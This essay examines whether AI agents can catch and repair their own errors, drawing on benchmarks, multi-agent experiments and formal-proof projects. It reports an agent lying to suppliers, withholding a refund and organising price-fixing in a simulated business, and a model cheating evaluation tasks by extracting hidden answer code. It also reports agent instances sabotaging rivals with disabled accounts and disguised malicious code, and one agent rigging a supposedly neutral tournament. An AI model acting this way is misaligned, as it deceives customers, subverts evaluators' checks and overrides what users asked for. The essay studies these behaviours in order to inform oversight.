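A copy can start with a *fresh context*, without having seen the conversation in which the first instance did the work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to repair real software and then rate whether the repairs were correct. They scored the ratings by the chance that a model would rate a working repair above a faulty one. The score was 0.99 when models saw the repair in a new conversation, but 0.89 when they rated it straight after writing it. In a test with insecure code, models were five times as likely to approve the code when the conversation implied that it was their own. Telling a model that it had written the code was not enough to cause this effect, and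 giving models more time to reason did not reliably remove the effect.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a similar pattern by planting errors. Fourteen open models often corrected an error in a user's message but continued past the same error in their own answer. On average, their accuracy was 64.5% lower in the second case. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models could correct themselves but were not doing so. This is encouraging for the argument from copies, but when Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and failed to correct, and showed them to the models as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This suggests that a change of context does not help models catch most of their real mistakes.

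The gain in ordinary reviewing may also be small. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. A review in a fresh session did better than a second review in the original session, but not reliably better than a single review there. The study is small, and Song discarded one set of results because he could not verify the records.

A copy can also have a *different role*. An instance assigned only to find faults in a program will look for different things from one that has to finish it. *ASAD* (2026) describes a system that passes a faulty program through a series of specialised agents. The first working version came from the first agent in 31% of successful repairs, from the second in 54% and from the third in 15%. The third agent mostly refined and checked the others' work. These figures show that handing work on helps, though some of the benefit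 may come from having another try.

Dividing work into roles can also make debugging harder. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team of four agents stalled on a bug in how a program laid out data in memory. The agent responsible for hardware knew the correct layout, but the agent writing the program had the wrong one in its code. They exchanged messages, agreed about the numbers and looked for the bug elsewhere. Every agent had permission to read the code, but none opened it to check. A single agent with both pieces of information would have seen the mismatch at once. A supervisor fixed the problem by diagnosing it and adding a new agent with orders to read the others' files. Loosemore and Goertzel had expected communication between AIs to matter little because so much research divides into separate parts, but a bug may involve more than one part.

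The third difference is *access to logs and tests*. The instance that did the work may report what it planned to do instead of what it did, and a log can show the difference. A test can also fail work that the instance rated as correct. Zhang and colleagues note that attempts at self-improvement usually level off after a few rounds when the model relies on its own judgment, and that even the most advanced systems depend on outside benchmarks to keep improving.

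Finally, a copy can *restore an earlier version*, which undoes the damage and helps to find the cause. If a fault appeared somewhere in the last 1,000 changes, the copy can test the version halfway through to learn which half contains the change responsible. Each test halves the number of changes left to check, so about ten tests are enough, as long as a single change caused the fault and the test detects it every time. An older version of the AI can also examine the newer one, and it will be free of any fault introduced since. But the older version may be less capable, and it won't help with a fault that was there from the start.

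### A training run that crashes

Suppose an AI is training its successor, and three instances of it share the work. The operator runs the training, and the other two are an investigator and a tester. On the third day, the measure of the new model's error stops being a valid number, and the training job halts.

*Noticing* is easy, because an automatic monitor stops the job and alerts the operator. Two chips have already failed that week, so the operator suspects that a third has failed. It moves the job to different machines and restarts it from the last saved copy. The job halts at exactly the same point. After hours of thinking about hardware, the operator begins to suspect the cables.

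*Finding the cause* is the investigator's job. It receives the code, the logs and the saved copy, but none of the operator's theories. The same crash happened on different machines, so it looks for something that stayed the same, and notices that the data arrived in the same order both times. It repeats the last stretch of training, recording the error after every step. The first invalid number comes from an empty batch of text, from which a filter had removed every document. The program divided zero by zero when it tried to calculate the average error per word for that batch.

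The investigator repairs the program by making it skip empty batches. The tester checks the repair without seeing the investigator's explanation. It confirms that the old program fails on the empty batch and the new one does not. Then it runs both programs on 1,000 ordinary batches and gets identical results. Training continues from the saved copy.

No person took part, and the instances needed only the skills of a competent engineer. The operator mistakenly stuck with its first theory, and the investigator avoided that mistake because it hadn't heard the theory. For breakdowns like this one, the respondent's argument looks right.

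The batch may have been empty because of a larger fault, such as a filter that wrongly treats all Thai text as spam. The repair would then have removed the only visible sign of that fault. A careful tester would ask why the text was missing, but if the model tends to regard a little missing data as harmless, all three instances will ignore it and the successor will be bad at Thai. Every test will still pass unless one of them is in Thai.

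### Can a flawed mind treat its copy?

Many flaws affect only part of a mind, whereas the engineer's comparison with paranoid schizophrenia treats a flaw as affecting all of it. An AI that makes mistakes with dates may still read a log well. The operator in the example, though wrong about the chips, was right to ask for help.

The respondent's answer, that a person with the illness might still lead someone else through therapy, has some support in practice. Mental health services employ peer support workers, who have had mental health problems themselves. *Development of a peer-supported, self-management intervention for people following mental health crisis* describes a programme of ten one-to-one sessions that such workers delivered after four days of training and a day's induction. Cunha, Santos and colleagues (2024) report in *Peer Support in Psychosis Care* that UK guidelines on psychosis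 include peer support in their advice, but they consider the evidence that it works inconclusive. The comparison supports the respondent only partly, because the programme gave workers a fixed plan and regular supervision rather than relying on their judgment alone.

A fixed procedure helps because some decisions no longer depend on the AI's own judgment, which may be at fault. An instance that overrates its own code can still run a test and report that the code failed.

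The engineer's objection stands when the fault is in the judgment the instances use for checking, as it was when EURISKO overrated the rule H59. Modern models can also make the opposite mistake and reject good work. In an experiment in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewed its own answers and sent back those it thought wrong. It detected more errors than any other reviewer in the experiment, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. The damage was small only because the model usually ignored the unjustified complaints and repeated its correct answer. If it had acted on all of them, it would have done worse than with no review. Self-review led to one useful repair for every 6.6 rejections, compared with one for every 2.3 when the reviewer came from a different family of models.

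A procedure does not fully solve this problem, because somebody has to choose the tests. In the crashed run, the tester could have checked whether the filter treated every language alike, but only if it had thought the check worthwhile. An AI that builds its successor may write both the code and the tests, and it may overlook the same things in both.

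## Whether current AI agents recover from their own mistakes

An instance that can repair its own mistakes doesn't need a copy or a person to do it. How much this matters depends on the length of the job. In Liang's example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. But if it catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 is left with a mistake, and the 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time.

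More generally, suppose each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and the agent repairs a fraction *r* of its mistakes. The chance of completing *n* steps is

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*

Repair therefore matters as much as accuracy. Raising the repair rate from 90% to 99% helps as much as cutting errors from one step in 100 to one in 1,000. On a long job of 1,000 steps, an agent that errs 1% of the time and repairs nothing succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. It succeeds 37% of the time if it repairs 90% of its mistakes, and 90% of the time if it repairs 99%.

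Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out the longest job that an agent can complete with probability *s* if each step succeeds with probability *p*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

Liang's intervals between human checks come from the same formula, with *s* set at 80%. In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" to argue that errors must overwhelm models that write text one piece at a time. But the formula also gives reason for optimism, because cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible job about ten times as long.

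These formulas assume that every step is equally risky and that the mistakes an agent fails to fix are a random sample of all its mistakes. If those mistakes instead come from a misunderstanding, like the bugs an AI might miss in its own program, running the same agent again may not help.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it averages the times of those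 who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, scores the results automatically, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those probabilities.

A 12-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents that succeed typically finish several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can replace someone who knows the project well, because the professionals came to the tasks without background, as a new employee or freelancer would, and probably took longer than an insider.

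Time horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

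The horizons at 80% are much shorter. Opus 4.6's was about 1 hour 10 minutes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Claude Mythos Preview, from later in the spring, at 4 hours. For the models of autumn 2026, Naam extrapolates from a general index of AI capability and projects roughly six hours for Google's and nine for OpenAI's, though the index may not track long tasks well.

Even the measured figures are rough. METR's 95% confidence interval for the length of task that Opus 4.6 completes half the time ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes a METR researcher, David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy". To find the limit of an agent's ability, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks in January, but the newest models could already do most of them. By May, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours from that collection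 was unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks.

Cheating makes the figures even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes passed without doing the work. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, but more than 270 hours if it counts as success, which is far outside the range the tasks can measure. Automatic tests can't distinguish cheating from legitimate passes, so METR has people review suspicious runs.

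The time horizon is indirect but useful evidence about debugging. METR describes a typical task of several hours as "iteratively debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems". An agent with a horizon of 12 hours must be finding and fixing the causes of many of its mistakes, because hardly anyone writes a day's worth of working code without making some. METR's scores are weaker evidence that agents notice their mistakes, since every task comes with a clear standard of success. An agent that knows what the program should do can run it and see that it doesn't do it.

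### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

In 2025 Toby Ord proposed a simple account of METR's early results, in an essay called *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* It compares agents to radioactive atoms, which have the same chance of decaying in each minute however long they have already lasted. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task (counting in minutes of human work), its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

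*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is its 50% horizon. A task twice as long as *T* succeeds a quarter of the time, and one three times as long an eighth of the time. The chance of success is 80% when *t* is 0.32 times *T*, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% one.

The measured gap is wider for recent models. The table compares the model's prediction with METR's estimates for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 (as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*) and Opus 4.6.

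| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | 80% horizon as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | about 3 h 50 min | 1 h 10 min |

For the two Claude models, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. They fail more often on short tasks than they would if their failure rate were constant, given how well they do on long ones.

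One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in how well they suit the agent. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate throughout each task, but its 50% horizon is 1 hour on half the tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon would be 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon just under 45 minutes, a ratio of about seven to one, even though Ord's model holds exactly within each half.

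METR's data on GPT-5 support this explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random slips, nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results, since an agent with a 50% chance on each attempt would fail all six attempts on only one task in 64.

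Alternatively, an agent's failure rate may fall during a task, perhaps because it learns how the program works or gets better at catching its own mistakes. Ord noticed that people's success declined more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict, and suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Averages over many tasks can't be used to tell whether an agent improves during a task or the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones. Noise may also explain part of the gap, because few tasks are long enough to estimate the 50% figure precisely.

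The tasks that GPT-5 failed in all six runs matter most to the dispute. Each run started afresh, yet more attempts by the same model did not help. The agent may have lacked some piece of knowledge or misread the problem in the same way each time. In either case, it failed to find the cause or make the repair. On the tasks with mixed results, a second attempt and a reliable test would often be enough. So the 50% horizon understates what an agent can do when it can retry, but only on some of the tasks.

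### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether an agent's error rate stays constant during a long job. METR's tasks mix many skills, so they designed a task that required almost none, and no planning or factual knowledge. They gave a language model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

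All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time without writing out any reasoning. But even the best model in this first test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models completed more turns before making an error than smaller ones did, although the small ones could already do each step.

The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the job went on. Long conversations might be harder to work with whatever they contain, or the models' own earlier mistakes might be affecting them. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

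Both effects occurred. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. A language model learns in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes may be another mistake. The first effect nearly disappeared in very large models, but the second remained. Telling a model to check its own answers did not completely eliminate self-conditioning, but removing the earlier part of the conversation helped.

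Self-conditioning makes it harder for an agent to repair itself, because one mistake makes later ones more likely, including mistakes made while attempting the repair. This is the closest the data comes to the engineer's claim that a flawed system is badly placed to fix its own flaw. But the effect disappeared in models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right.

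Reasoning also increased how much the models could do in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models could add no more than about six numbers at once with 80% accuracy. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Taking a majority vote among several attempts helped only a little, so for this kind of work one longer chain of thought helped more than several parallel ones.

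The reasoning models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they seem to have ignored their mistakes rather than found and corrected them. It would be too strong to say they had learned to debug. The scoring would not have revealed a repair either, because it counted a turn as correct if the model updated the total correctly, whether or not the total was right beforehand. The experiment shows that an old mistake need not produce new ones, which makes the old one easier to notice and repair, but it doesn't show that a model will do either.

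The addition task is also unusually simple. Sinha and colleagues found signs of self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which agents shop on a simulated website. A shopping agent that ignored its history would repeat its searches and lose track of what it had bought, so it has to use its record of past work while allowing that the record may contain mistakes. The addition task hardly tests this.

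### Vending-Bench

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave agents a longer and messier job in Vending-Bench, a benchmark published in February 2025. The agent runs a simulated vending machine business. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. None of this is difficult, but a run can involve more than 20 million tokens (short pieces of text), so a small confusion has a long time to grow.

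Some agents did well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, in which agents misread delivery schedules, forgot about orders, or got caught up in irrelevant drama from which they rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these collapses and when an agent's working memory filled up, so forgetting was probably not the main cause.

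In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock the machine with goods that had not yet arrived. When this failed, it decided the business was finished and declared it closed. The simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging the daily fee. The agent mistook the charges for a financial crime and tried to report them to the FBI.

This is almost exactly the engineer's silly loop. The agent noticed something was wrong, since it kept objecting to the fee. But it didn't find the cause, because it never questioned its belief that the business had closed. A person who glanced at the delivery date could have fixed the problem in a minute.

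Later models have done much better. In Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs introduced in November 2025, an agent again starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.5 finished with just under $5,000 on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, three months later, with about $8,000. An agent that spent most of the year arguing about a fee could not earn that much, so prolonged collapses must have become less common. Occasional ones could still have happened, because four runs averaging $10,000 and one ending with nothing would also average $8,000.

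Andon Labs reports a different problem with Opus 4.6. The agent promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get better prices. In a version with several competing businesses, it organised a price-fixing agreement. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so this may be obedience as much as drift. But it makes noticing the problem the hard step in debugging, because anyone checking the balance would see a collapse, while an unpaid refund leaves the balance higher.

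A simulated business is also more forgiving than a real one, because its customers and suppliers are programs and nothing outside the simulation depends on them. Anthropic had an agent run a real shop and found that people were much harder to deal with.

### What the tests leave out

Both METR's tasks and Vending-Bench give the agent a definite aim and a score. Lee points out that in ordinary work it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. In those cases, an agent has to work out what would count as a mistake before it can test for one.

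Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that, for such reasons, METR's results are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. The tasks are scored automatically, hardly any involve scarce resources, none involve other agents, and very few punish mistakes. The last difference matters most for debugging, because an agent that breaks a program in a test environment can try something else, but one that deletes a customer's records may be unable to restore them.

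Witkin's conclusion goes too far, because the tasks include real faults in real code, and agents now fix faults they couldn't fix two years ago. But the results probably overstate how well agents recover elsewhere. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when their work is judged as a whole instead of by whether it passes a test. The second finding suggests that agents often finish without noticing what is still wrong.

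The difference is large even inside AI companies. Naam calculates from the companies' own data that agents reach 80% success only on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's comes from how each measures task length, since an expert who knows the code can be several times faster than METR's newcomers. Some of the rest comes from work that only looks finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI need close supervision because assignments that seem complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to fix.

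METR has started to test models' judgment directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In another task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The second result matters for the last step of debugging, checking the repair, because an AI that builds its successor may also have to write the tests.

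## Whether copies catch each other's errors

An AI that cannot fix its own mistake might ask other instances for help. Suppose three of them check a repair, and the majority decides whether it works. Each checker is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them happen to err on the same repair, which has probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

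Suppose that 6 of those 10 percentage points are mistakes that all three share, perhaps because they learned the same false fact. On those repairs, all three vote the same wrong way. On the other 94%, each checker errs independently with probability 4/94, so wrong majorities there add about half a percentage point to the overall error rate. The majority therefore errs about 6.5% of the time, more than twice as often as before.

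Extra copies help only with mistakes that the copies make independently. Eleven independent checkers would reach a wrong majority about 0.03% of the time. Once shared mistakes are included, eleven checkers still err 6.0% of the time, and adding more copies can't bring that below 6%. Letting a single objection block a repair doesn't help either, because no copy will object to a mistake that they all share.

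One way to make critical software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately, then use the output that most versions agree on. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that such programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Instances of one model have the same parameters, so they may be even more likely to share errors than programs written by different people.

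### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random. In a collection of 349 models, where most questions had more options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

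Models from the same company shared somewhat more of their errors, but using models from different companies did not prevent shared errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same pattern using a finer measure that corrects for accuracy and includes the probability a model assigns to each option.

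The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it isn't comparable to the 6 points out of 10 in the voting example. People would probably also tend to pick the same wrong options, since some are more tempting than others. When very accurate models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the key may occasionally be wrong. Even so, as models improve, their mistakes become fewer but more alike, which weakens the LessWrong respondent's argument.

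Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the scores were too high for models less accurate than the grader, because some of their wrong answers matched its own. More accurate models scored too low because they lost marks for correct answers to questions the grader got wrong. A laboratory that relied on an old model to grade a better successor could therefore miss some of the improvement.

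Copies of a model can behave very similarly even when they are free to differ. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same moment. Each could choose any name for its branch of the code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. Over half wrote either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned one another. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in ordinary use because they will have different contexts.

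### Why a copy can still help

Tsui found that models overlook errors in their own answers that they correct in a user's message, which is the best evidence that a copy can catch errors the original missed. The effect was smaller in the commercial models than in the open ones, but still large. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy was 52.5% lower when the error was in its own text, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4% lower. When responding to other people's errors, models also used words that signal a correction, such as "but" or "wait", 74% more often on one set of mathematics problems and 180% more often on another.

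This favours the parallel-instances side, because a second instance reads the text as someone else's and can use knowledge that the first failed to apply. In the psychiatric comparison, the patient reasons soundly about everyone's case except his own, so a copy of him could reason soundly about his.

But this only works for errors the model can recognise, which excluded most natural errors in Tsui's tests. In the voting example, a fresh instance can remove some of the 4 points of independent error but does little about the 6 points that come from a shared false belief. Song cites a survey by Kamoi and colleagues that found no successful correction using feedback from prompted language models alone, except on tasks exceptionally suited to it. Most of this evidence comes from models that did not reason at length before answering, and later models may do better.

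### Teams that argue themselves into error

Instances that can talk to each other often do no better than separate reviewers. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues studied seven popular systems for running teams of agents on more than 200 tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), which reviews their results, reports that teams frequently did hardly better than a single agent. About 42% of the failures came from the way the system was set up, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from poor cooperation, such as agents working from conflicting assumptions, and the rest came from failing to check the work or stopping too early. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) compares this to human organisations, which can fail badly even when their members are very able.

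These are mostly faults of organisation rather than shared blind spots, so better-organised teams of the same model might avoid them. But discussion can also create errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. The agents mostly had trouble recovering from mistakes and reaching a decision, and many failures emerged only after they had seen each other's answers. Because the study covers only failed runs, it doesn't show how often discussion helps.

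In Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but some agents also had private information that should have changed the decision. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so only 17–36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The groups failed because agents either didn't mention what only they knew or went along with the others once a consensus had formed.

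This suggests that copies are better checkers if each commits to a judgment before seeing the others' judgments, and that one instance with good information can be more useful than a committee.

A team's structure and size also matter. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a Google study, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations and six benchmarks. It found that teams performed worse when their way of coordinating did not suit the task. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications were most efficient with about eight agents. Beyond that, each agent used more tokens on average as the team grew. The study measured efficiency by token use, however, and a laboratory in a hurry might accept a less efficient team that finished sooner.

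### A manager with the same blind spots

Anthropic had an AI agent called Claudius run a shop in the company's office. In the first phase of the experiment, Claudius lost money and gave too many discounts. *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Anthropic added a manager agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model as Claudius.

With the manager in place, discounts fell by about 80% and the shop gave away half as many items. But the manager approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the whole price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have been despite the manager. The two agents also sometimes spent the night sending each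 other messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic changed their instructions.

When a staff member proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents liked the idea. Another staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The manager cancelled the plan as soon as it was told, but neither agent had thought to check whether the contract was legal.

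Anthropic concluded that the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because it was the same model. It suspected that training them to be helpful had made both too eager to please. Requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer worked better than adding the manager. So did having a separate agent design and order merchandise, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. Better models and tools also helped, so the manager was not the only change, and the experiment used models from 2025. The experiment still closely matches the engineer's picture of a patient treating his own copy.

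### When instances get in each other's way

Instances can also get stuck because each is doing its own job properly. In another of its experiments, Anthropic told three instances of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others. Each kept finding that its changes had been undone and concluded that someone was obstructing it on purpose. The instances disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs. Some disguised malicious code as another instance's work.

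Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each of several models, with each run lasting four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, meaning that all three agents agreed on how to settle the conflict. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In *Tre agenti Claude sullo stesso codice*, an Italian report on the tests, Bai (2026) puts the share that ended by force at about 60% for these two models. The Mythos models often locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce, so greater ability did not simply make agents more peaceful.

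In many of the runs that ended well, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. Anthropic does not say how many runs included that request. Asking was sensible because the fault was in the instructions, and only the people who gave them knew which language they wanted.

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents broke the deadlock without a person's help by holding a tournament to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers accepted the result. But the agent working in the language Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others while favouring Rust. The tournament also decided the matter by performance instead of by what people wanted, so the losers gave up what their users had asked for.

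Agents on a team can also cooperate when they should object. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviews cases in which groups of agents misbehaved. It describes one group in which there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

### A million steps without an error

Voting among copies has worked well on at least one long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system, MAKER, treated every move as a separate small task, had language models vote on it, and completed the puzzle without an error.

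A simple calculation shows why voting can help so much. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would make about 1,000 mistakes over the puzzle's roughly one million moves. Now suppose the model votes on each move until one answer has three votes. If errors are independent and all wrong votes go to the same wrong move, that move wins about once in 100 million times. The chance of even one mistake in the whole puzzle is then about 1%.

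If every copy makes the same mistake on just one move in 100,000, voting will let through about ten wrong moves, and the solution fails. MAKER showed signs of this problem, because a few moves needed many more votes than the rest. It reduced the problem by "red-flagging", which means throwing out answers that look unreliable, for example because they are too long or in the wrong format.

Splitting the work also avoided the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed, since no agent had to continue a long record of earlier mistakes. But the Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because a simple known rule gives the correct move at every point, so the copies are unlikely to share a misunderstanding. Dividing AI research in the same way would require breaking it into a million small questions, each with a clear answer, and deciding what those questions are is much of the work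 of research.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The most impressive work by teams of agents is in mathematics, where agents have translated existing proofs into Lean, a programming language for proofs. A program checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows. People had expected a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. In August 2026, agents running an internal Anthropic model finished one that was 13 million lines long. By November, Anthropic had repeated the proof with a much larger team.

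| Project | Agents | Time | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August | dozens | 11 days | stated the theorem in one line, provided a platform, occasionally set priorities |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, repeat | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | provided 60 statements to prove, an outline, definitions and 47 proved lemmas |

In the August run, instances of one model caught each other's errors. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents usually checked that a statement was true before others tried to prove it, which exposed several false statements early. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine. Another agent worked out that case in full and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma. The two agents had the same parameters, but the second used a different method that did not depend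 on the first agent's argument.

Lean would never have accepted a proof of the false lemma, but it would not have reported that the lemma was false, so agents might have spent days on failed proofs. The reviewers saved that time. If they all missed an error, Lean still kept it out of the finished proof.

The agents repaired the mathematics themselves, but people diagnosed and repaired a breakdown in how the agents worked together. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), they also duplicated one another's work. The project recovered when Anthropic moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform designed by a group at Columbia University. It kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which others, so each agent could see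 what needed doing. This human intervention is as important to the dispute about debugging as the proof itself.

By the repeat run, the agents needed much less help of this kind. iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how a lead agent took ten minutes to set up a shared database where 999 helpers could pick up tasks and record results. The lead agent first divided the statements among groups of 16 or 17 agents. After 27 minutes, it put aside 47 statements that the helpers thought were too hard and moved almost everyone to ten easier ones. The team proved all ten in about 70 minutes. Later, the helpers began creating and choosing tasks without waiting for orders.

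The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion. About 750 helpers split it into 2,418 tasks and finished it shortly before the end. The team had an easier start than the August team, because people gave it the main intermediate statements and some finished lemmas. But it organised itself, which the first teams had failed to do.

The company Axiom Math combined the two approaches when its agents translated the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of more than 7,600 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, quotes a staff member who said the company imposed a loose hierarchy but let agents find their own tasks. One of the company's Lean experts also taught the agents what good work looks like, because a proof can pass every check and still be hard for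 others to build on.

### How much the outside check explains

Teams of agents have done best where they could test their work against something outside their own judgment. They did badly at supervising a shop, at choosing between job candidates, and at designing a computer game, where they had no test for whether a person would enjoy playing it. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a game, and all the results were poor, whether or not the agents had assigned roles or a chief executive. Newer models combined their code far more successfully than older ones, but the games were still slow to learn and hard to use.

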